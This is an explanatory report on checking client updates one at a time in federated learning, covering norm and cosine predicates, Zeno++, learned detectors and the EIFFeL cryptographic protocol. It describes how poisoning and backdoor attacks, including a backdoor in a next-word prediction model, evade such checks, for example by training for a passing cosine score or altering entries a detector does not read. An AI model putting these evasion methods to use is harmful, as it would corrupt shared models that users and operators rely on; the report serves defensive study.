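# Checking client updates one at a time in federated learning: the general method, its limits, and its combination with defences on the aggregate

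## What is a client update, and what does it mean to check one?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, banks or hospitals. The clients send a central server only changes to the model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name, and Google has since used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a cross-device setting, with up to ten billion phones and other devices, from a cross-silo setting of 2 to 100 organisations. The difference matters for defence because a typical cross-device round draws on 50 to 5,000 devices, and any one device will probably take part only once, so the server has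 no history to judge it by.

The server cannot directly verify how a client produced the change it sends. A faulty or malicious client can send a meaningless or harmful one. One family of defences therefore tests every incoming change against a fixed rule and drops the ones that fail.

### One round of training

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) breaks a round into four steps. The server sends the current model to the participating clients. Each client trains that model on its own data. The server collects and combines the results, then applies the combination to the shared model.

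Write w for the model's parameters, a long list of numbers. Client i starts from w, trains for a while and ends up with its own version wᵢ. Its client update is the difference:

uᵢ = wᵢ − w

A client update is a vector with one entry for each model parameter. One of the small image classifiers that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 parameters, and most current models have far more.

If the client took a single step of gradient descent, uᵢ would be the gradient of the client's error multiplied by the negative step size. Clients usually take many steps, because computing a step on the device uses fewer resources than sending an update. The result is then not the gradient of any particular function, but the server treats it as one, so it is called a pseudo-gradient.

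The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging. If client i trained on nᵢ examples and the participating clients hold n examples between them, the new model is

w′ = w + Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) uᵢ

McMahan and colleagues wrote this as an average of the models wᵢ, which is equivalent because the weights nᵢ/n add up to 1. The sum on the right is the aggregate. The client may be the one reporting nᵢ, in which case it can gain extra weight by exaggerating the number unless the server caps it.

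Two measurements of an update come up constantly. The norm is its length:

‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)

where u₁ to u_d are the entries of a single update. The cosine similarity of two updates u and v compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). Take u = (3, 4), which has norm 5. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long but has cosine similarity 1 with u. The vector (−3, −4) has the same norm as u and cosine similarity −1. So a rule about length alone treats u and its exact opposite alike, while a rule about direction alone treats u and a million times u alike.

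Honest updates vary on both measures because clients hold heterogeneous data. McMahan and colleagues assume that no single user's data represents the population. A teenager's phone and a lawyer's phone, for example, will send a keyboard model updates that point in different directions. Any rule strict enough to be useful therefore risks false rejection, the removal of an honest client's update.

### Why a plain average is fragile

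Suppose the model has a single parameter and ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine of them send 1 and the tenth sends −100. The average is

(9 × 1 − 100) / 10 = −9.1

and the model lurches in the direction opposite to the one nine clients in ten sent.

The client could have made the average any value, not just −9.1. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that when the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, one client can make the result equal any vector it chooses. The client subtracts everyone else's contribution from its target and divides by its own weight. To make the average above equal −5, it sends −59. It needs to know what the others sent to hit a target exactly, but a rough guess is enough to cause damage.

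### What attackers want and what they can do

Attacks described in the literature have two main aims. Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower the shared model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack is meant to add hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while ordinary accuracy stays high. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels every car that has a racing stripe as a bird and handles other pictures normally. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of the chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

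Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or untargeted attacks are more worrying. *CARVY-FL* (2026) puts backdoors first because untargeted attacks lower accuracy on clean data, which gives the operator a chance to react. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues nearly the reverse, because a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy can't know that it could have reached 85%, so a modest untargeted attack can run for a long time. Both seem right about attacks of different sizes, since an operator can easily notice a collapse in accuracy but not a loss of a few points.

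In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a client's training data, say by flipping the labels, and leaves the client's software to train on it as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and sends an arbitrary vector. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function max(x, y), whose slope in either variable is always 0 or 1. No training data can produce a slope of 7, but an attacker who writes the vector directly can send any number. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% success on the backdoor by model poisoning, compared with 400 by data poisoning.

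Data poisoning can still do serious harm. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that any attack with arbitrary gradients can be turned into one that only changes data. Their proof covers personalised federated learning, where each client ends up with its own model, and it assumes a standard guarantee that enough honest data leads to a nearly correct model. Whether a client manipulates its data or its gradient, the server receives a vector with no record of how the client produced it.

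Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows. An attacker that controls a client has the current shared model, that client's data and that client's update. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, take this as the default. Blanchard and colleagues assume much more. Their malicious clients read everybody's updates, know how the server combines them and collude, meaning that they coordinate what they send. *FLAegis* (2025) assumes that malicious clients may see one another's updates but not the honest ones. This middle position looks like the most realistic of the three for a phone network. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, point out that an attacker who wants to read the honest updates before sending its own has to wait for the slowest client, and may then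 miss the deadline.

It is prudent to assume that an attacker fully knows the defence. In EIFFeL, the rule is public by design so that honest clients can test their updates before sending them. A dishonest client can also test its update and adjust it until it passes. Any fixed rule has to withstand this kind of adaptive attacker.

Assumptions differ most on the number of malicious clients. FLAegis allows any share below half. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on untargeted attacks typically assumed 20% to 50%, which they consider absurd for large deployments. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. They put the realistic ceiling at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Random client selection makes attacks harder still. Chen and colleagues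 calculate that if the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of controlling at least 4 of the 10 selected.

With shares that small, Shejwalkar and colleagues call even plain averaging "highly robust", but their own results are less reassuring. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, but model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. Even when malicious clients are a tiny share of the population, one can still end up in a round. At 0.01%, about one in ten rounds of 1,000 clients will contain a malicious client, and the −9.1 above required only one malicious client.

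### When the server cannot look

An update can reveal the data it was computed from. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, note that in a common design for keyboard models, the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words the user recently typed. Their remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose one client holds 1, another holds −100, and their secret is 40. They send 41 and −140, which add up to the correct total of −99 because the secrets cancel. The real protocol does this for every entry of the vector, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that each masked number on its own looks completely random.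 But because the server can't see the −100, it can't reject it or trace it to the client that sent it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SAFELearning*, observe that most existing detection methods need the unmasked updates and so don't work with secure aggregation. Not every operator has this problem, since Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not use secure aggregation.

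### Where a defence can act

A defence can check each update on its own. The simplest example is a limit on the norm. The server sets a threshold τ in advance, accepts an update u if ‖u‖ ≤ τ, and drops it otherwise. (Shejwalkar and colleagues test a version that shrinks an overlong update to length τ instead of dropping it.) In the ten-client example, a limit of 2 removes the update of −100, and the average returns to 1.

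The server can also compare updates with one another, which is called cross-update comparison. Krum, a method from Blanchard and colleagues, selects the update that is closest to its nearest neighbours. It would pick one of the 1s, because they are close together and the −100 is far away.

A defence can also examine the aggregate or the finished model instead of individual client updates. *BaFFLe* (2020), for example, tries to detect whether the shared model has acquired a backdoor in a given round. In our example, a defence at this level would have only the −9.1 to work with. It could reject the whole round, including the honest clients' work, but it could not identify the client responsible.

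These approaches fail in different circumstances. If the tenth client sends −1, the norm limit accepts it, but comparison with the other nine flags it as an outlier. If nine malicious clients send −100 and one honest client sends 1, comparison flags the honest client instead, while the norm limit still classifies all ten correctly.

### The strict definition

A per-update check is a test whose result depends only on the update u and on parameters fixed before u arrives. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues express such a test as a validation predicate, a function Valid(u) that returns 1 to accept the update and 0 to reject it. The fixed parameters may include a threshold, the current shared model or a set of test examples that the server holds. If changing other clients' updates can change the result while u and these parameters stay the same, the test is not a per-update check.

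Some tests appear to check each update on its own but depend on other clients' updates. A fixed norm limit of 2 qualifies as a check on a single update, but a limit equal to the median norm of the round's updates does not, because other clients can change it. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) describes a server that checks whether an update "in isolation" would improve or worsen the model, but its formula compares the model plus this update with the model plus all the others. Comparing the accuracy of the model plus this update with that of the current model would remove the dependence on other clients.

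The line between checking a single update and comparing updates is a little arbitrary when earlier rounds are involved. The current shared model is built from past updates, but it still counts as a fixed parameter because it is the same for every client and the server set it before the round began. A rule that compares a client's new update with its old ones counts as cross-update comparison.

The literature uses "anomaly detection" for both per-update checks and cross-update comparison. Bagdasaryan and colleagues apply it to detectors that measure the cosine similarity between a submitted model and the current shared model, which fit the strict definition of a per-update check. In *GShield* (2025), the "Anomaly Detection" phase scores updates against a profile of normal behaviour that the server learned by clustering clients' updates, which is cross-update comparison. From here on, this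 report uses "per-update check" only in the strict sense and classes any method that draws on other clients' updates as comparison, whatever name the literature gives it.

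## How can many different checks be written as one rule?

The server can use quite different checks as versions of one validation predicate, Valid(u), such as a limit on an update's length or a test of how well the model performs once the server has applied the update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues built EIFFeL to enforce whatever predicate the operator publishes. They state that it can enforce any defence that can be expressed as anomaly detection on one update at a time, and an operator can run several at once. *zk-DEAP* (2026) credits EIFFeL as the first framework to enforce arbitrary constraints on updates that the server cannot read.

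Most predicates consist of a score and a threshold. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines the score as a function D(u) and counts an update u as malicious when D(u) is above 1. For a norm limit τ, D(u) = ‖u‖/τ. EIFFeL's cryptography also requires the predicate to be an arithmetic circuit, meaning a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications with public parameters.

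EIFFeL's security model also assumes that every honest client's update passes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a client that finds its update fails has no reason to take part. Their proof that the system accepts every honest update relies on this assumption, so it doesn't show how often a particular predicate would reject honest clients with unusual data. That rate depends on the predicate and the data.

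### Four geometric predicates

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried four predicates, all of which treat the update as an arrow and measure its length, its direction or both. The norm bound is the length limit from the ten-client example:

accept u if ‖u‖ < τ

The norm ball uses a reference update v, which the server computes by training on a clean dataset of its own. An update passes if it lands close enough to v:

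accept u if ‖u − v‖ ≤ τ

The cosine check compares the update's direction with that of u′, the change that the whole system made to the shared model in the previous round:

accept u if cos(u, u′) ≥ τ

The EIFFeL paper reverses this last test, accepting values below the threshold, which looks like a slip. One of the two works it cites for the test is *FLTrust* (2020), in which the server gives an update more weight the closer its direction is to a trusted reference, and no weight if the cosine is negative. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) also treats a larger cosine as better. The other work EIFFeL cites, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, gives less clear support. They write in one passage that a scaled-up malicious model has a greater cosine similarity to the previous shared model than honest ones do, which would call for a maximum. A few lines later, their attacker evades the test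 by training for a higher cosine, which only makes sense against a minimum.

The fourth predicate is Zeno++, from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*. They designed it for asynchronous training, where the server applies each update as soon as it arrives and so has no batch of other updates to compare it with. The server first rescales u to the same length as v, giving g = (‖v‖/‖u‖) u. Then:

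accept if γ (v · g) − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

Here γ is the server's step size, ρ sets a penalty on length, and ε adds slack. Xie and colleagues write the rule for gradients, which point the opposite way from updates, but changing the sign of both u and v leaves their product the same. The EIFFeL paper has ‖g‖ where the original has ‖g‖².

The rescaling makes the rule simpler than it looks. Since g and v have the same length, v · g equals ‖v‖² cos(u, v), and dividing everything by γ‖v‖² leaves

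accept if cos(u, v) ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

So Zeno++ is a cosine test whose threshold depends on the length of the reference. The missing square matters when that length is far from 1. If ρ/γ is 0.5 and ε is 0, the original rule accepts any cosine of at least 0.5, whatever the length of v. The misprinted rule would require a cosine of at least 0.5/‖v‖. When ‖v‖ is 0.1, that threshold is 5, which no update can reach.

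### The same four updates under each test

Take a model with two parameters and the reference v = (1, 0), and let four updates arrive:

- a = (0.9, 0.3), an ordinary honest update
- b = (−0.9, −0.3), which is a with its sign flipped
- c = (9, 3), which is a multiplied by ten
- d = (0.6, 0.7), which agrees with v only in part

With v standing in for u′ in the cosine test, the results are:

| Update | Norm | Distance from v | Cosine with v | Norm bound, 1.2 | Norm ball, 0.6 | Cosine, 0.5 |
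|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.95 | accept | accept | accept |
| b | 0.95 | 1.92 | −0.95 | accept | reject | reject |
| c | 9.49 | 8.54 | 0.95 | reject | reject | accept |
| d | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.65 | accept | reject | accept |

The norm bound ignores direction and rejects only c, while the cosine test ignores length and rejects only b. If the cosine test's inequality were printed the wrong way round, the test would accept b and reject the other three.

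The norm ball accepts only a, because it restricts length and direction together. Any vector within 0.6 of v has a length between 0.4 and 1.6 and a cosine with v of at least 0.8.

Zeno++ with ρ/γ = 0.5 and ε = 0 gives the same results as the cosine column. It handles c better, however, because the server applies the rescaled vector (0.95, 0.32) instead of the original (9, 3). A predicate only returns 1 or 0, so it cannot rescale an update. An operator who writes Zeno++ as a predicate must therefore also make sure that clients submit the rescaled vector, or the server will apply c at full length.

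Update d is hard to judge because it could come from an honest client whose data the server's clean dataset barely covers, such as someone who types in two languages when the server has examples of only one. It could also come from an attacker who took an honest-looking 0.6 along v and added 0.7 in a direction of its own choosing. The two numbers are the same in both cases, so no function of u alone can tell them apart. Tightening the norm ball until d fails would also exclude some honest clients.

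The cosine test also looks more effective in two dimensions than it is on real updates, which have many thousands of entries. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the updates from different participants were almost at right angles to one another. If 100 updates of equal length are all at right angles, even their own average has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of them, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject every update. FLTrust's cut-off of zero is much looser, and an operator who wants a stricter one first has to measure what honest updates look like.

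### Setting the threshold

Operators usually measure this with clean data that the server holds. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set aside 10,000 examples from each training set as a public dataset and computed the thresholds and v from it. An operator can divide the clean examples among simulated clients, train each one for a round, record the scores and choose a limit that nearly all of them meet. A server could also use a similar method that Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe for an attacker guessing a secret norm limit. In their word-prediction task, the attacker trained trial models on deliberately hard examples, with common words as input and rare words as output. Only the longest 5% of honest updates would have exceeded a limit set at the average norm of those models.

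Ten thousand examples is a lot, since it is a sixth of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. FLTrust needs only about 100, which a company can collect by hand, and mentions that Google has its own employees type with Gboard to collect such data. Xie and colleagues suggest a trusted third party, or a group of trusted participants who upload data with noise added for privacy. The weakness of all these sources is that employees and trusted volunteers are not a random sample of users. FLTrust still worked in experiments where the clean data differed from the clients' data, provided the difference was not too large.

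The reference also goes stale, because the right direction changes as the model improves. Xie and colleagues let the server refresh v in the background, so that v lags the current model by at most k updates. In their proof that training converges, the remaining error grows with k², the mismatch between the server's and the clients' data, and the slack ε. A larger ρ speeds up convergence but lets fewer updates through.

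### Joining checks with AND

Since every predicate returns 1 or 0, an operator can join two by multiplying the results:

Valid(u) = Valid₁(u) × Valid₂(u)

An update then has to pass both. Joining the norm bound to the cosine test removes b and c and keeps a and d, which is arguably the best outcome available here, and neither test achieves it alone. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) uses such a pair. The server trains a reference model on clean data and publishes it with two thresholds, one for the cosine similarity between a client's model and the reference and one for the distance between them. Each client then proves that its model meets both.

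Requiring clients to pass every check increases false rejections. If each of two checks wrongly rejects 5% of honest clients, together they reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Ten such checks with independent errors would reject about 40%. The false rejections are also spread unevenly, because a client with unusual data is likely to fail several checks at once and will probably fail them again in the next round.

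How well an AND works also depends on the checks in it. In this example, adding the norm ball to the other two checks gains nothing, because its only effect is to reject d. An operator can make the combination less strict by adding up the scores and applying one threshold to the total, so that a strong result on one test makes up for a weak result on another. The result is still a per-update check if every score comes from a per-update check.

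### Checking what the update does

Geometry is an indirect way to judge an update. The server could instead apply the update to a copy of the model and test the result on labelled examples. Bhagoji and colleagues describe such a check on accuracy. With the current shared model w as a fixed baseline in place of their comparison with the other clients' updates, it becomes

accept u if acc(w) − acc(w + u) ≤ γ

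where acc is the accuracy on the server's validation examples and γ is now the largest drop the server will tolerate. (Their printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, which would let through an update that ruins the model, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) If w is 91% accurate and γ is 5 points, w + u has to reach 86%. Bhagoji and colleagues warn that a large γ catches little, while a very small one flags honest clients because of ordinary variation in their data and training. The server can change γ from round to round.

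In practice, many honest clients may fail this check. Bagdasaryan and colleagues examined 100 rounds of training on an image classifier that had already reached 91% accuracy. They found that honest participants often submitted updates with extremely low accuracy, which they attributed to the uneven spread of image classes across clients and a high learning rate. For example, a client that trains mostly on pictures of cats and trucks will bias its copy of the model towards those two classes. That copy performs poorly on its own, but it may still contribute something useful when the server averages it with dozens of others. The check doesn't measure this contribution because it tests the update alone and at full strength.

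A gentler version measures the loss, the numerical error that training tries to reduce, after a small step in the direction of the update. Gauntlet, a scoring system for open training runs, uses a loss-based score, and so does Zeno+, the prototype of Zeno++. In Zeno+, the server rescales the update, takes a step of size γ along it, and measures how far the loss falls on a batch of validation examples. It then subtracts the length penalty and applies the threshold. This requires running the model for every arriving update, so in Zeno++ Xie and colleagues replaced the measured fall in the loss with the estimate γ (v · g), which is accurate for small steps. The server computes v once and reuses it for many updates. Zeno++ therefore approximates a behavioural check, even though its formula contains only lengths and angles.

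To run a behavioural check, the server needs labelled validation data, enough computing power to run the model for each update, and access to the update itself. If the server can't read the updates, it could in principle ask for a proof that w + u passes. The circuit for that proof would have to run the whole network on every validation example, so it would be far larger than a circuit for a norm or an inner product.

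### Checks that the server learns

An operator who doesn't know which measurement will expose a bad update can train a second model to recognise normal ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, use an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a much shorter vector and then tries to rebuild the original. After training on normal updates it rebuilds similar ones well and strange ones badly. If ũ is the rebuilt version of u, the score is the reconstruction error

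Err(u) = ‖u − ũ‖²

Full updates were too large for the autoencoder, so Li and colleagues fed it 3,000 entries picked at random from one layer of the model.

They tested the method on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with 20 clients in each round and 30% of them abnormal. The abnormal clients flipped signs, added noise or trained to increase the error. Dropping the clients the autoencoder flagged gave nearly the same accuracy as plain averaging with no attackers. Under sign flipping, the method beat the geometric median, an averaging rule that resists outliers, by at least 10 percentage points.

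The reconstruction error fits the form Valid(u), but the full method doesn't. Li and colleagues divide each client's error by a number based on the lowest error in the round, and in their tests they drop every client whose score is above the round's average. Unless all the scores are equal, some are above average, so this rule drops honest updates even in a round without an attack. Replacing the average with a fixed limit, taken from the errors on past updates, would solve that problem and make the method a per-update check.

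The server also needs earlier updates to train on, which it must be able to read and most of which should be honest. Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates, though it could instead train on updates from simulated clients with clean data. Making such a predicate public is also risky, because an attacker who knows which 3,000 entries the autoencoder reads can leave those unchanged and put everything harmful in the rest.

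### Combining several scores today

Recent systems tend to combine several scores and keep information about each client between rounds. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) gives each client three scores per round: the cosine similarity between its submitted model and the shared model, the gap between its norm and the round's median norm, and the change in validation accuracy when the server applies its update. The first is a per-update check and the third can be one, but the second depends on the other clients' updates through the median. A weighted sum of the scores goes into a trust value that carries over from round to round, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning raises, lowers or holds each client's trust. The trust value scales the client's weight in the average.

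Palit reports modest results from a small test on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. The test used 10 clients, 20% of them malicious, and half of the clients took part in each round. The final model was 61% accurate, and the backdoor still worked 41% of the time. The detection score (ROC-AUC) was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a random controller and with two simpler learned ones, accuracy ended near 16%, not much better than guessing. Palit also tried dropping scores to imitate secure aggregation, but even the version with only the cosine needs a separate number for each client, which a server under secure aggregation could not compute for itself.

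### Tests that don't fit, and how to convert some of them

Krum can't be written as Valid(u), because it uses the distance between every pair of updates. Nor can any rule based on rank, such as keeping the shortest 80% of updates or taking the median of each entry. With such a rule, the same update can pass in one round and fail in the next because different clients took part. A client also can't test its own update in advance.

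Proving that a server or client applied these rules correctly is also awkward. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that such a proof must follow the same steps whatever the data, because steps that varied would reveal something about the data. Sorting requires many comparisons, and even one takes a fair amount of computation. They therefore replace medians and Krum with a filter based on cosine similarity to a reference. That reference is the sum of all the models clients submitted in the current round, so the filter still involves a comparison across clients, even with a fixed threshold.

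Their filter would become a per-update check if it used the sum from the previous round as its reference. The server publishes that sum before the new round begins, so every client is checked against the same reference and no client can change it with its current update. The cosine predicate in EIFFeL already works this way. The server doesn't need to publish its reference u′ separately, because anyone who has the last two versions of the shared model can subtract one from the other.

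The same approach works for several other rules. The server can publish a limit of, say, twice last round's median norm instead of using the current median. If last round's median was 0.95, the limit is 1.9, and c fails while a, b and d pass. Instead of keeping the shortest 80% of updates, the server can publish the norm that separated the shortest 80% last round, but then the share that passes may not be 80%. For Krum, the nearest equivalent is probably a norm ball around the last aggregate. This is a much cruder test, because Krum depends on where this round's updates are densest, while the ball's centre is fixed by the previous round.

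Converted rules have two weaknesses. If attackers influenced the last round, they also influenced the reference that the server now checks honest clients' updates against. And some references aren't available under secure aggregation, where they would be most useful. The server knows the last aggregate, but not the last median norm, which it could only get from the individual updates.

Some tests can't be converted into a function of a single update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues discuss a defence that looks for suspiciously similar updates, since one attacker may be sending them through many accounts. Each of those updates may look normal on its own, so the test has to compare several.

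### What happened when EIFFeL ran the four predicates

In experiments published in 2022, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the four geometric predicates still worked inside EIFFeL. They trained image classifiers on four datasets: MNIST, EMNIST (a larger set of handwritten digits), FMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each round had 100 clients, of which 10 were malicious, or 5 for the backdoor attacks.

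The malicious clients used seven attacks. Three were simple: one flipped the sign of an honest update, one scaled it up and one added random noise. Two more, Min-Max and Min-Sum, assume the attacker has seen all the honest updates. Min-Max moves the malicious update as far as possible from the honest average while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum does the same but limits the sum of the malicious update's distances to the honest ones. The last two were backdoors that made the model classify the digit seven as a one and green cars as birds, respectively.

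To keep the cryptography practical, EIFFeL compressed each update with a random projection, which multiplies a long vector by a random matrix to produce a much shorter one. This roughly preserves the relative sizes of norms and inner products, which are all that the four predicates use. The baseline was the same predicate applied to full, unprotected updates. EIFFeL nearly matched this baseline on the first three datasets, even though it compressed 60,000 parameters into 1,000 numbers on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by about 7%, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues attribute to compressing 273,000 parameters into 10,000 numbers.

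These results are good evidence for the general form, since one system ran four quite different predicates without being rebuilt for each. They are weaker evidence about the predicates themselves, because the clean dataset came from the same source as the clients' data, which is close to the best case. Also, none of the seven attack definitions refers to the predicate's threshold, although the threshold is public and an adaptive attacker would start from it.

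## How can a check be enforced when the server may not see the update?

EIFFeL ran its four geometric predicates on updates that the server never saw. Each client has to supply a zero-knowledge proof that Valid(u) = 1, because a malicious client that only had to report the result of the check would report a pass. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data.

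### The goal

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call the goal secure aggregation with verified inputs. Let H be the set of honest clients in a round and A the set of clients whose updates the server accepts. The server's output must be

Σ uᵢ over all i in A, where A contains all of H and Valid(uᵢ) = 1 for every i in A

The protocol may fail to deliver this only with negligible probability. A malicious client can still be in A, provided its update passes.

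The privacy condition is that the server and the malicious clients, even working together, learn nothing about the honest updates except their sum and that each one passes the check. The formal definition uses the sum of the honest updates, not the sum of all accepted ones, because malicious clients know their own updates and can subtract them. If nine of ten clients conspired with the server, the sum of the honest updates would be the tenth client's update, and no protocol that outputs a sum could hide it.

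The definition assumes that the server may violate clients' privacy but will run the check honestly. This is reasonable because the server's operator wants to keep bad updates out of its model.

### Splitting a number among several clients

EIFFeL relies on Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a number into shares so that a few shares reveal nothing and a larger group of them reveals the number. To share the number 7 among five clients, pick a random slope, say 5, and draw the line 7 + 5x. The shares are the heights of the line at x = 1 to 5:

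12, 17, 22, 27, 32

Any two shares determine the line, and the secret is the line's height at x = 0. A single share is useless, because a line through that point can cross x = 0 at any height. The real scheme uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which makes every possible secret equally likely. A scheme that requires more than two shares uses a curve of higher degree instead of a line.

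Clients can add shared numbers without learning them. Suppose a second secret, 3, has the line 3 + 2x and the shares 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. Each client adds its two shares, and the results are 17, 24, 31, 38 and 45. These lie on the line 10 + 7x, so the server can recover the total, 10, without learning that it came from 7 and 3.

The extra shares also let the server correct lies. If the third client reports 50 instead of 31, the other four points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through more than two of the five. The server can therefore ignore the false point. Two lying clients could prevent this by choosing false points that line up with one of the honest ones. Two different lines would then each pass through three points, and the server couldn't tell which was right.

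The same reasoning gives EIFFeL's limit on malicious clients. Suppose m of the n clients in a round are malicious. The curve must have degree m, so that recovering a secret takes m + 1 shares, one more than the malicious clients hold. The other n − 1 clients check each client's update, and at least n − 1 − m of them report true points. A rival curve can pass through m false points and cross the true curve at no more than m others, so it fits at most 2m points. The true curve is certain to fit more points than any rival if n − 1 − m is greater than 2m, which means m must be less than a third of n − 1. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state the condition as m < ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 clients, the system tolerates 32 malicious ones.

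### Proving a calculation on shares

Clients can add shares on their own, but a predicate such as a norm limit also needs multiplication. EIFFeL handles this with a secret-shared non-interactive proof, a technique from an earlier system called Prio. The client submitting the update does the multiplications itself and proves that it did them correctly.

Suppose the update is (3, 4) and the norm limit is 6. The check calculates two products, 3 × 3 = 9 and 4 × 4 = 16, and compares their sum, 25, with 6² = 36. The client finds a polynomial f through the first factors, f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 4, which gives f(x) = x + 2. The second factors are the same here, so g(x) = x + 2 as well. The product of f and g is h(x) = (x + 2)², which gives the two results, h(1) = 9 and h(2) = 16. The client splits its update and the coefficients of h into shares and sends them to the other clients, who can use them to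 calculate shares of every intermediate value, including f and g.

They then test whether h equals f × g at one random point. Suppose a malicious client holds (3, 40) but sends the h from the honest example to make its second square pass as 16. Its real f is 37x − 34. At x = 10, f × g is 336², or 112,896, while h is only 144. Two different polynomials of degree two can agree at no more than two points, and the client doesn't know the test point when it commits to h. In EIFFeL's experiments, the circuits had fewer than 40,000 multiplications and the test point came from a range of about 2⁵⁶ numbers, so a cheating client would have succeeded about once in a trillion attempts.

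The clients do all this on shares and publish only two results for each update. One is the output of the predicate, which should be 1. The other is a digest of the difference between h and f × g at the test point, which should be 0.

### EIFFeL step by step

Nearly all messages go through a public bulletin board, a log that everyone can read and nobody can erase. The exception is the total that each client sends directly to the server at the end. The protocol has four steps within one round of training.

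1. Each client posts a public key, so that the others can send it encrypted messages. The server posts the predicate.
2. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares, encrypts one set for every other client and posts them. It also posts a check string, which lets a recipient test whether a share is genuine.
3. The clients check the shares, the server announces the random test point, and each client posts its share of the two results for every update. The server reconstructs the results, correcting false shares as above, and publishes a list of rejected clients.
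4. Each remaining client adds up its shares of the accepted updates and sends the server one total. The server reconstructs the sum of the accepted updates from these totals.

Most of the complications come from disputes in the third step. A client that receives a bad share can flag the sender, but a malicious client could also flag an honest one. If at least m + 1 clients flag the same sender, at least one of those clients is honest, so the server rejects the sender. If fewer do, the sender has to publish the disputed shares so that anyone can test them. An honest client loses no privacy by publishing, because only malicious clients would flag it, and they already hold those shares. The server also rejects any client that flags m + 1 or more others, since at most m clients are malicious.

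The server could cheat by putting an honest client on the rejected list. But all the result shares are public, so the client can show that it passed, and the other clients then refuse to continue.

A client that withholds its result shares also goes on the rejected list. This makes sense against an attacker, but it also rejects an honest phone that loses its connection at the wrong moment. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say that extending the protocol to handle honest dropouts is straightforward, but their version does not include the extension, which leaves a real gap for phones.

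### What EIFFeL costs

In measurements published in 2022, a round of EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and updates of 1,000 numbers. With 250 clients it took 10.4 seconds. BREA, an earlier system that also removed bad updates but leaked the distances between them, took 18.5 times as long with 250 clients. The EIFFeL times come from two Amazon cloud machines, in Ohio and Oregon, so phones would probably be slower.

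If the share of malicious clients stays fixed, the load on each client grows in proportion to the length of the update and to the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients and 10,000 numbers per update, each client needed about 11 seconds of computation and transferred 132 MB. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compare the transfer to 26 seconds of full-HD video and consider it acceptable because most clients rarely take part.

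This overhead is less acceptable for models of realistic size. At 132 MB for every 10,000 numbers, the 1.66-million-parameter image classifier from McMahan and colleagues would need about 22 GB per client in every round, and a billion-parameter model would need about 13 TB and nearly two weeks of computation. These are linear extrapolations, and better engineering would reduce them, but not by the factor of many thousands that a phone would require.

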